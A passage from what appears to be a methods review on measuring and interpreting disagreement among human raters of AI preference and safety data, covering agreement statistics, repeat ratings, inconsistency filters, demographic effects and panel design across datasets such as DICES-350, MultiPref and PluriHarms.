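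A low value between pools doesn't always mean that they differ, because noise within each pool also pulls it down. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the two internal values:

normalised κ_x = κ_x / √(κ_X × κ_Y)

For "awe", kappa between raters in Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but kappa among raters within each city was also only 0.12. The normalised figure is 0.69, so the two cities differed much less than the raw kappa suggests. For "sadness", the normalised figure was 0.91.

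A safety team could use this to check a new vendor by having trusted policy experts rate a few hundred of the vendor's items, with at least two experts per item. The team would then compare agreement among the vendor's raters, agreement among the experts, and agreement between the two groups. High agreement among the vendor's raters combined with low normalised agreement between the groups would mean that the vendor's raters consistently apply a different standard from the experts.

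### Reported figures and how to compare them

Few of the published agreement figures for preference and safety data measure the same thing, although they look alike. The rows marked "history" describe datasets from 2022 and 2023, whose raters judged responses from models much weaker than today's.

| Data | Judgement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic data, 2022 (history) | Better of two responses, researchers against crowdworkers | 63% |
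| BeaverTails, 2023 (history) | Response safe or unsafe | 82% |
| BeaverTails, 2023 (history) | More helpful of two; more harmless of two | 62%; 61% |
| DICES-350, 2023 (history) | Conversation safe, unsafe or unsure, within groups | Alpha 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Better of two responses, or neither | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Aegis2.0, 2025 | Conversation safe or unsafe | 74% |
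| *But what is your honest answer?*, 2025 | Honesty and manipulativeness of responses | Alpha −0.03 to 0.20 |

Agreement figures for the Anthropic data can easily mislead. The data have only one rating per item, so nobody can calculate how well the original raters agreed with one another. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had new people judge some of the items. Their alpha was 0.25, and they matched the original label 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found 59% agreement, but between pairs of new raters who could answer "neither". Given how often their raters used each of the three answers, chance agreement was about 36%, so 59% corresponds to an unweighted kappa of 0.36. If raters choose between only two answers and use each half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and 59% corresponds to a kappa of 0.18, or half as much agreement beyond chance.

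Converting BeaverTails' 62% agreement on helpfulness in the same way gives a kappa of about 0.24, and InstructGPT's 73% gives about 0.45. These kappas are fairer to compare than the raw percentages, though the responses and instructions still differed. BeaverTails' raw agreement on safety was much higher, at 82%, but converting it requires the share of "unsafe" labels. The kappa would be 0.64 if half the labels were "unsafe" but zero if only a tenth were.

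Dsouza and Kovatchev provide the cleanest test of rating formats, because the same people judged the same responses by scoring them individually and by comparing them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for individual scores and 0.43 for comparisons, so they found no support for the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. They report that agreement on comparisons rose to 0.72 after they removed the 13% of items with the widest disagreement. Removing disputed items always raises agreement, so the increase is little evidence of the quality of the remaining items.

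Even perfect instructions would leave some disagreement, because people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters who repeated a comparison after three days chose the same response as before 68% of the time. A new project can learn more from a pilot that gives the same items to two groups of raters than from any of these benchmarks. If it publishes the individual ratings, others can calculate whichever statistic they need.

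## Separating mistakes from real differences of judgement

Agreement statistics show how far raters split on an item but not why. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to go three days without eating, and the response gives practical advice on fasting. Three raters call it safe and two call it unsafe. The two dissenters may have been tired and misread the response. The guidelines may not say whether fasting advice counts as encouraging self-harm. The prompt may be ambiguous, because the user could be preparing for a religious fast or could have an eating disorder. Some raters may have had no real opinion and picked an answer because the form required one. Or all five may understand the case the same way and disagree about how much risk an adult should be free to take.

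More votes help when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. If they disagree because they hold different values, extra votes only give a more precise estimate of how they are split, and a majority label hides that split.

| Source of the split | If the same rater judges the item again | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or fatigue | Often a different answer | Collect more ratings |
| Unclear instructions | Usually the same answer, because each rater sticks to one reading of the rule | Rewrite the guidelines |
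| Ambiguous prompt | Depends on which reading comes to mind | Add the missing context |
| No settled view | Close to a coin toss, or whatever the wording suggests | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Different values | The same answer | Keep both views in the data |

### Why more raters cannot tell the causes apart

Two hypothetical pools of raters compare the same two responses, A and B. In the first pool, nobody has a firm preference, and each person picks A with probability 0.6 every time they see the pair. In the second pool, 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.

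Two raters from the first pool agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the second pool, two raters agree if both belong to the A camp or both to the B camp, which also has probability 0.52. Adding raters doesn't help distinguish the pools, because in either one each new person drawn at random picks A with probability 0.6. With ten raters or a thousand, the votes on this item have the same distribution in both pools, and so does every agreement statistic based on one rating per person.

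The pools look different only when the project asks the same people again.

| | Everyone wavers | Two fixed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different raters agree | 52% | 52% |
| A rater repeats their own answer | 52% | 100% |

The difference matters for training because a model that always gives response A suits everyone in the first pool about equally well, but gives 40% of people in the second pool the response they always reject.

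Real pools fall somewhere in between. Suppose each rater has their own probability of picking A, and these probabilities have an average of m and a variance of V across raters. Two different raters agree with probability C, and a rater repeats their own answer with probability S:

C = m² + (1 − m)²

S = C + 2V

The total variance of the votes is m(1 − m), which equals (1 − C)/2. The share of it that comes from lasting differences between people is therefore:

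V / (m(1 − m)) = (S − C) / (1 − C)

If raters repeat their own answers 80% of the time but agree with each other only 52% of the time, they disagree with themselves 20% of the time and with each other 48% of the time. Real differences of judgement then account for 0.28/0.48, or 58%, of the disagreement between raters, and individuals' wavering accounts for the other 42%. This is the formula for kappa, with agreement between raters in place of chance agreement. The calculation assumes that raters judge the item afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, the share attributed to real differences comes out too high.

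Comparing raters' answers across items can partly replace asking them the same question twice. If the same 40% of raters favour refusals on item after item, the division between raters is stable. This works only for divisions that recur, so it helps little with an unusual item.

### Repeat questions in practice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats. At least 20 other items should separate the two copies, and the second should preferably appear in a different session. In their cost estimate, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000.

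They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate an individual's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater repeats their answer 80% of the time in the long run, 15 repeats will typically give a result anywhere from 60% to 100%. Fifteen repeats could expose someone who clicks at random on easy items, but they can't rank ordinary raters. The 500 repeats together estimate the pool's consistency to within about four percentage points, so a small number of repeats is more dependable for measuring the pool than for measuring individuals.

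A project can also ask raters to rejudge only the items they disagreed on. Suppose one rater picked A, another picked B, and both judge the item again. In the pool with two fixed camps, both repeat their answers. In the wavering pool, the first repeats A with probability 0.6 and the second repeats B with probability 0.4, so on average they repeat their answers half the time.

Repeat ratings cannot separate different values from different readings of the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers next week, so their disagreement will persist even if they hold the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. Another option is to give a clearer definition to a randomly chosen half of the raters. If those raters disagree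 among themselves less than the rest do, some of the disagreement was probably about meaning. The new definition has to explain the question without prescribing a verdict, because a rule that all fasting advice is unsafe would also produce agreement, even among raters who think the rule is wrong.

### Ten reasons for a split preference

*Diverging Preferences*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, looks for the causes of disagreement in the items themselves. The researchers published the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had released only combined labels. They counted an item as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of the items in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

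Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging items from each dataset and drew up ten categories of disagreement. To check the scheme, three of them separately classified 50 more items from each dataset. They agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. An item can fall into several categories, so the shares of items in each category add up to more than 100%.

| What the disagreement was about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
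|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: each response fits a different reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
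| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one example of an underspecified task, a user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other starts to imitate its command line. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a sentence of context would show which one the user wanted.

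Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and that treating them as noise is a mistake. The evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim. The "errors" category covers false statements and broken outputs in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. It doesn't cover the raters' own slips, which can't be seen in the text. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button on a pair that differs in length, a researcher who reads the pair later may well attribute the split to length. Each rater also judged each item only once, so the data can't show whether someone who chose the shorter response would do so again. The study does show that most split votes have a plausible explanation other than a faulty response.

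Disputes about refusals matter most for safety, and they are common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Only some are conflicts of values that a dataset needs to preserve. When two refusals differ only in tone, a company can choose one style and write it into its guidelines. Guidelines can't as easily settle whether the model should answer at all, because either choice will leave some users worse off.

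### Confident models and divided raters

If split votes have real causes, a reward model should be less certain about those items. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 items held out from MultiPref. Their Bradley-Terry model, trained on majority labels, gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, 80% when raters diverged, and 82% when raters on both sides had strong preferences.

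Training on every individual rating instead of the majority label lowered the first two figures to 67% and 66%. The model became less confident about everything but still did not distinguish contested items from agreed ones. The researchers also tried to detect contested items by looking for small score differences. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, and the researchers' own versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

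AI judges showed a similar pattern. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73% of comparisons where people agreed and 74% where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 65% and 57%, so the judge was somewhat more cautious about contested pairs there. When people disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

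A benchmark scored by an AI judge can penalise a cautious developer. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred compliance every time. Six of the other prompts were underspecified and at least one model asked for clarification, but that response lost five times. The samples are small and the judges date from 2024 or earlier. Still, a team that has decided to refuse whenever any rater objects should check whether its benchmark counts those refusals as failures.

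### When the question changes the answer

Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of 720 items comes closer to a repeat test, because each rater both scored the responses individually and compared them in pairs, with "neither" as an option. The researchers converted the scores into choices so they could compare them with the same rater's pairwise choices.

Raters' comparisons matched the choices derived from their own scores 60% of the time. Two different raters agreed 59% of the time on comparisons and 54% on choices derived from scores. Changing the format therefore altered the answer about as often as changing the rater did. Most of a rater's changes between formats were small moves to or from "neither", and only 12% were outright reversals. Weighted kappa was 0.50 for raters compared with themselves and about 0.40 for raters compared with each other.

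The result doesn't show how much of the change came from the format. Some raters would have changed their minds if they had seen the same format twice, and only a third session could have measured that. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" vague, so raters could apply one standard to single responses and another to pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also measured how much the most disputed items in the two formats overlapped. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrelated sets of about the same sizes would overlap by 0.11 to 0.16, so a few items do seem to be difficult in either format. Pooling the ratings from both formats raised alpha on the most disputed comparisons from −0.69 to −0.11, which still means no agreement. Some rise was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected these items for their extreme disagreement. Language models didn't help find these items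 either, but the study tested only small models, with up to 8 billion parameters.

The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. One researcher picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

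Changes in wording affected the scores in two ways. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only one point because the changes cancelled out. In the reactor pair, 24% of raters changed their score by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Adding more raters would smooth out the first kind of instability but not the second. Three pairs are too few to show how common either kind is, and some raters may have seen a real difference between requests that the researcher considered equivalent.

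### Filtering out inconsistent raters

If wavering raters add noise, removing them should improve the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that a filter changed 18.6% of majority harm labels in PluriHarms, but that filter does not use repeat questions.

It uses an "inconsistency ratio" based on different prompts about the same theme. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept a theme label only if all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's harm scores. They then divided it by the average variance of equally large random sets of prompts that the same person had rated:

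inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, while a low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to everything in the theme. Ghafouri and colleagues read a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, but it can also mean the rater doesn't distinguish between mild and serious cases. Suppose one person scores five prompts about self-harm at 90 each, while another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 depending on what each asks for. If both people's scores on random sets of prompts have a variance of 800, the first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is 1. Yet the second may be the more careful rater and might give the same scores a month later.

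Raters with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. Random clicking is one possible explanation, because it would pull down the average on prompts that most people rate 70 or 80. But people who accept some requests within a theme and reject others will also have higher ratios and lower averages than people who object to the whole theme.

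To test the effect of filtering raters, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the boundary for harm. The label differed from the full pool's on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got the headline figure of 18.6% from these counts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many labels near the boundary change merely because different people are voting.

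The filter removes raters, but it's unclear how much noise it removes. Age, gender, race, income and politics explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter doesn't appear to single out a demographic group. It does remove many of the more permissive raters. If their permissiveness reflects a considered view, removing them favours one side of a disagreement, and the result is treated as better data.

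The study's statistical model gives another reason not to exclude raters entirely. Of the variation left after accounting for raters' traits, about 11% came from differences between raters and 51% from differences between themes. Most raters were steadier on some themes than on others. Dropping a rater for erratic scores on privacy would also discard their steady scores on child safety.

A small part of Ghafouri and colleagues' study covers people who rated the same response more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no preference to report. They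 attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem either balanced or evasive.

The 44 cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on judgement. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, but a misplaced click on the scale would leave the same record. The distinction may not matter much for greetings, which a project can leave out of its preference data. It matters more when a rater gives erratic answers about a safety topic, because the rater may need a break, better instructions or an "unsure" button.

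### What an unstable preference is worth

An unstable preference can still be informative. A rater who would pick A in 75% of the situations in which they might see an item has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. In a pool where everyone picks A 60% of the time, a reward model trained on all the votes will predict a preference for A with a probability near 60%, which describes those raters accurately. Excluding them for failing a repeat test would discard accurate information about their preferences.

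Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for preferences that depend on which legitimate consideration comes to mind. They argue that it fails when a person has no preference, because the model then has nothing to learn, and when a choice depends on wording or position, because the model then learns something irrelevant.

If 20% of votes are random and the remaining raters pick A 75% of the time, the overall share for A is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%, or 70%. The preference for A looks weaker than it is, but A still wins. The effects of position or wording can reverse a preference. If half the raters always choose whichever response comes first, A always comes second, and the other raters still pick A 75% of the time, the share for A falls to 37.5%. Randomising the order or varying the wording handles this problem better than excluding raters, because it keeps their real preferences in the data.

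The researchers did not test whether filtering or reweighting by consistency produces a better reward model. Until someone does, it seems safest to use consistency scores to decide which raters and items to look at more closely.

### When both responses are acceptable

A forced choice can also split raters when nobody objects to either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hidden Consensus* by asking 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses individually as acceptable or unacceptable. The 107 prompts covered locally sensitive matters, such as language, religion and work. Each prompt had three responses from different language models, and three of the raters judged them.

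On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two responses each had support from two or more of the three raters. Choosing a single winner would discard the other supported responses. One example the researchers give is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

Chua and colleagues argue that such cases reflect different cultural and historical perspectives, each of them valid. Their main figure, the share of prompts with two or more responses that had majority support, is weak evidence for this. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that many at random, the share would still have been about 80%. The raters' written reasons are better evidence. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted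 a more pragmatic response, but only two accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

A reward model that learns from comparisons can give two equally popular responses nearly equal scores, so the claim that standard training discards these alternatives is also too strong. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. More is lost when a project keeps only the winning response as an example to imitate. One easy change is to let raters mark both responses as acceptable, so that the project doesn't mistake a choice between two good answers for a conflict.

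### Raters whose state changes

Asking raters the same question twice can miss an influence that is present both times. Strain may be one such influence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional comfort and unconditional validation, but this is untested. The working conditions they cite are mainly those in content moderation and safety labelling.

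Their argument about the consequences is mathematical. Suppose a share f of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the more comforting response by δ. The overall share of votes for that response then rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, it rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly increases the score difference by:

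ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.12

Reinforcement learning can magnify the change. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, and the weaker the penalty, the more a small difference in reward matters. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. A small shared bias could therefore matter, but the values of f and δ are only illustrations.

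The hypothesis makes predictions that a company could check. A rater's preference for validating responses should grow as they see more distressing content, and this preference should differ most on prompts about crisis or loss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count stable choices, both within sessions and over time, as evidence against their hypothesis, provided the analysis accounted for changes in topics, models and guidelines. Testing the first prediction requires individual ratings linked to each rater's work history, which companies seldom publish.

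The timing of repeat questions matters. A rater who judges an item twice at the end of a long shift may give the same strained answer both times and appear to have a settled preference. A better design puts one copy early in a shift and the other late in a different shift. For half the items, the late copy should come first, to separate the effect of strain from that of having seen the item before.

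## Choosing raters so that more than one set of values counts

If five raters share a background and outlook, another five people like them would probably label an item the same way, but all ten would represent only one point of view. Redundancy therefore makes a label repeatable without making the raters diverse. A project can also have diverse raters without redundancy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRISM, the set of chatbot conversations, has 1,500 raters but only one per prompt. Its pool is diverse, but it can't show how two groups would judge the same response.

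### Who sits on a random panel

Suppose 20% of a large rater pool belong to a group whose members notice a kind of harm that others tend to miss. If the project draws K raters at random for each item, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.8^K.

| Raters per item | No members of the group | Some members, but fewer than half | A majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
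| 5 | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 7 | 21% | 76% | 3% |

If a group makes up 20% of the raters and its members always vote together against everyone else, they decide 20% of the labels when each item has one rating, but only 6% when a majority of five decides. Adding raters and taking the majority therefore makes the labels steadier partly by removing the minority's view. Soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer, avoid this because the group's average share stays at 20% however many people rate each item.

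A project would need 14 random raters per item to be 95% sure of including at least one member of the group, and 59 if the group made up only 5% of the pool. Even then, that one person may not see the harm, or may be outvoted. Homan and colleagues found that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters chose "unsafe" for the chatbot's cheerful reply about the lynching tree. At those rates, a panel of five White raters would have a 25% chance of producing an "unsafe" majority, and a panel of five Black raters an 84% chance. Replacing one of the five White raters with a Black rater raises that chance from 25% to only 36%. Including one rater from the group records another view, but under majority voting it usually doesn't change the label.

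### Quotas, balanced panels and weights

A quota reserves a number of seats on each panel for members of a group. This guarantees that the group is represented, but it can overload its members if the pool has few of them. Suppose a pool of 100 raters includes two members of the group, and the project wants one of them on every panel of five for 10,000 items. Those two people would have to rate 5,000 items each, while the others would rate about 400. Their personal habits would then be mistaken for the view of the whole group. The alternative is to recruit more members, which takes time and money.

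Setting quotas for combinations of traits also increases the number of raters needed. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) planned to recruit 120 raters for DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations. The raters were to be divided equally among 12 groups, made by crossing three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Adding two genders and three levels of education would have produced 72 groups and required 720 raters at the same group size. Even with the simpler plan, the age bands ended up unequal. After the researchers removed 19 of 123 recruits for poor work, 49 of the remaining 104 belonged to Generation Z and only 27 to Generation X or older.

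A balanced panel gives every group the same number of seats. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) collected one rating per item from each of six groups, with each person rating about ten items. The paper describes a trade-off between covering more kinds of items and covering more kinds of people while keeping the pay fair. Equal seats are good for comparing groups, but they don't estimate what the public thinks, because a group with 60% of the population would provide only one-sixth of the ratings.

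Weighting corrects the proportions afterwards. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of the raters, the project can count each member's vote twice and reduce the weight of the others to match. Survey researchers call this poststratification. The price is a noisier result, which a standard formula expresses as an effective number of raters:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Giving a group's votes more weight reduces the effective number of raters. If 10 of 100 raters belong to the group, doubling their share of the vote to 20% leaves the equivalent of 90 equally weighted raters. If only two belong, each needs 10 times the average weight to reach the same share, and the 100 raters count as 38. Weighting also can't help an item whose panel has no member of the group, because there is no vote to weight.

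All three methods require the project to know who its raters are, and published data often lacks that information. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no rater demographics. Thirty-three give age and only three give political leanings. Collecting more detail creates a privacy problem, since a few traits can identify a person. Homan and colleagues had one nonbinary rater in their pool and merged several small ethnic categories to protect raters' anonymity.

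A model that predicts how members of a group would rate an item can't make up for a lack of raters from that group. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) warns that such predictions risk assigning one opinion to everyone in the group. It recommends using them to find items on which a project should consult more people from a particular community.

### What two rounds of 40 ratings found

The best evidence on how groups differ in judging chatbot safety comes from a group of related Google studies. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) used 96 raters in India and the United States to judge 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each conversation received 40 ratings on each of 24 safety questions. Four months later, the researchers repeated the study with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round.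 The two rounds produced nearly two million answers.

Raters split on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 on each side. Three raters drawn at random would still all agree on about a quarter of these, so a project that collects three ratings per item would treat many of them as settled.

To compare groups, the researchers coded each rater's answers on a conversation as 72 zeros and ones, three for each of the 24 questions, and counted the entries that differed between two raters. Each different answer changes two entries, so half the count is the number of questions the raters answered differently. On average, two raters in the United States differed on about 1.1 questions, and two raters in India on about 2.3. Two women differed on 1.3 and two men on 2.1.

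Much of the gap between men and women seems to come from a small part of the pool. The researchers recruited through two platforms. Indian men from the smaller one differed from each other on 4.4 questions, but that platform supplied only 12 Indian men and women in total. Among American raters on the same platform, men and women varied by nearly the same amount. The researchers call the difference between the platforms significant in their abstract but not significant in their results. Some of the variation also comes from raters being inconsistent, since 11 of the 19 who returned contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times.

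Groups of raters are easier to compare in DICES-350 because every rater judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different conversations. This design required 36,400 conversation ratings, enough to cover about 12,000 conversations with three raters each. The results still depend on how agreement is measured. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed with each other most by a chance-corrected measure, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most common answer.

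### How much groups explain

Homan and colleagues pooled the ratings from all these rounds, which covered 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In their statistical model, each rating depends on a baseline for the rater, a baseline for the conversation, and the rater's race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. The model also adjusts for the round of data collection, because the last round had more unsafe conversations. The ratios below come from the version of the model without combinations of traits. A ratio above 1 means a greater tendency to rate conversations as unsafe.

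| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian and White raters | 3.08 | 2.17 to 4.39 |
| Indigenous and White raters | 2.27 | 1.24 to 4.23 |
| Black and White raters | 1.14 | 0.78 to 1.70 |
| East Asian and White raters | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Women and men | 1.25 | 0.98 to 1.59 |
| Trend from younger to older raters | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.74 |

One passage in the study reverses the effect of age, but the ratio and the discussion both indicate that younger raters flagged more. The ratio for South Asian raters is harder to interpret because the model had no term for country. Many of these raters presumably lived in India, so their ratio may reflect where they lived as much as their ethnicity. There were only ten Indigenous raters, and they came from very different communities.

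Combinations of traits mattered too. South Asian women were especially likely to flag a conversation and East Asian women especially unlikely, so an average for women would hide both tendencies. The severity of a conversation also affected groups differently. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would say "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts called benign to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it differed by only 11 points. Some combinations are too rare to support a conclusion. For Indigenous raters without a college education, the estimated ratio was 3.12, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71.

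These differences are large enough to change labels, but they explain little about any particular rater. Demographic traits, their combinations and the round of collection together accounted for about 30% of the variation in ratings. Adding baselines for individual raters and conversations raised this to 60%, but a model with only those baselines reached 59%. The estimated spread between raters also barely changed, from 2.33 without demographics to 2.25 with the traits and their combinations. It should have fallen much more if people differed mainly by group.

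Demographic traits also barely predicted which PluriHarms raters scored consistently. A demographic quota is therefore an indirect way to get a range of values. It guards against missing a harm that one group knows well, but two members of the same group may still disagree about most items. A team that cares about a particular division, such as attitudes to risk or religion, could ask raters about it directly and balance the panel on their answers.

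### What the majority label leaves out

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines which judgements a majority vote removes from DICES-350. The researchers listed features of each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". They then searched for short combinations of features that predicted when most members of each demographic group would say "unsafe", and compared these with the combinations that predicted the overall majority label.

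In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, apparently because it didn't correct the false claim, while older raters were more likely to accept the reply. Most demographic groups had rules like this, which identified conversations that the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe.

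Some of these rules do not reflect a group's values. Oesterling and colleagues also found raters who marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues report 123 raters per conversation, including the 19 whose work Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had rejected.

They propose adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. By design, each rule can only mark more content as unsafe, so no group's objection is lost. This has the same drawback as an any-flag rule. Suppose six groups each object to a different 5% of the content, which everyone else accepts. The combined rules would forbid 30% of the content, and the model would follow a stricter standard than any of the six groups wants.

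### Diverse raters need diverse responses

Raters can choose only among the responses they see. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If every response shown is secular, even a perfectly representative panel can't show how many people would have preferred a religious one.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Researchers had written or selected three of the responses to range from traditional to secular values, or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. In all five countries, preferences centred near the balanced response but extended far in every direction. Much of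 the variation therefore lies within each country, and a quota by nationality would miss it.

The 21 language models they tested covered a far narrower range. In English, the models' answers leaned almost entirely toward secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of the US participants' preference scores. Four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four responses that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

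They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. For 2,215 of the raters, they balanced age, gender and ethnicity. They paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so part of the dataset combines redundancy with diversity.

| | Anthropic data (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
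|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Raters in balanced subsets | None | 473 | 2,215 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several people rate the same prompt. MultiPref already had four raters per pair, though that is far fewer than Community Alignment's ten. Community Alignment records general preferences, so we can't tell from it how the same people would judge a dangerous request.

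### Whose judgement a rating should record

How much diversity a project needs depends on what it wants from its raters. Black raters were far more likely than White raters to see a harm in the lynching-tree reply. For a second example, suppose a user asks how a contraceptive implant works and the chatbot explains. A religious group makes up 15% of the rater pool, and 90% of its members call the explanation unsafe, as do 2% of the other raters.

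Some developers want raters to apply a written policy. Coyne describes such raters as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Disagreement is then an error to correct, and Coyne considers worries about an unrepresentative pool misplaced, because the raters aren't supposed to represent anyone but the designers. This approach settles the contraception example, since the policy can allow medical information and raters who object must still mark it safe. It handles the lynching-tree reply well only if someone has foreseen such a case. Otherwise the Black raters who flag the reply look like poor raters, and the project may remove people who could have improved the policy.

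A policy can still take account of where people live. Raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, decide whether a response enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger under the laws and customs of the country concerned. They consult written standards in borderline cases. The Indian English group included two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. This group is diverse by Coyne's definitions because it covers a range of relevant differences, but it is not representative because India is mostly Hindu. Diversity helps a project find harms that only some people would recognise. Finding out what most Indians consider acceptable requires a much larger, representative sample.

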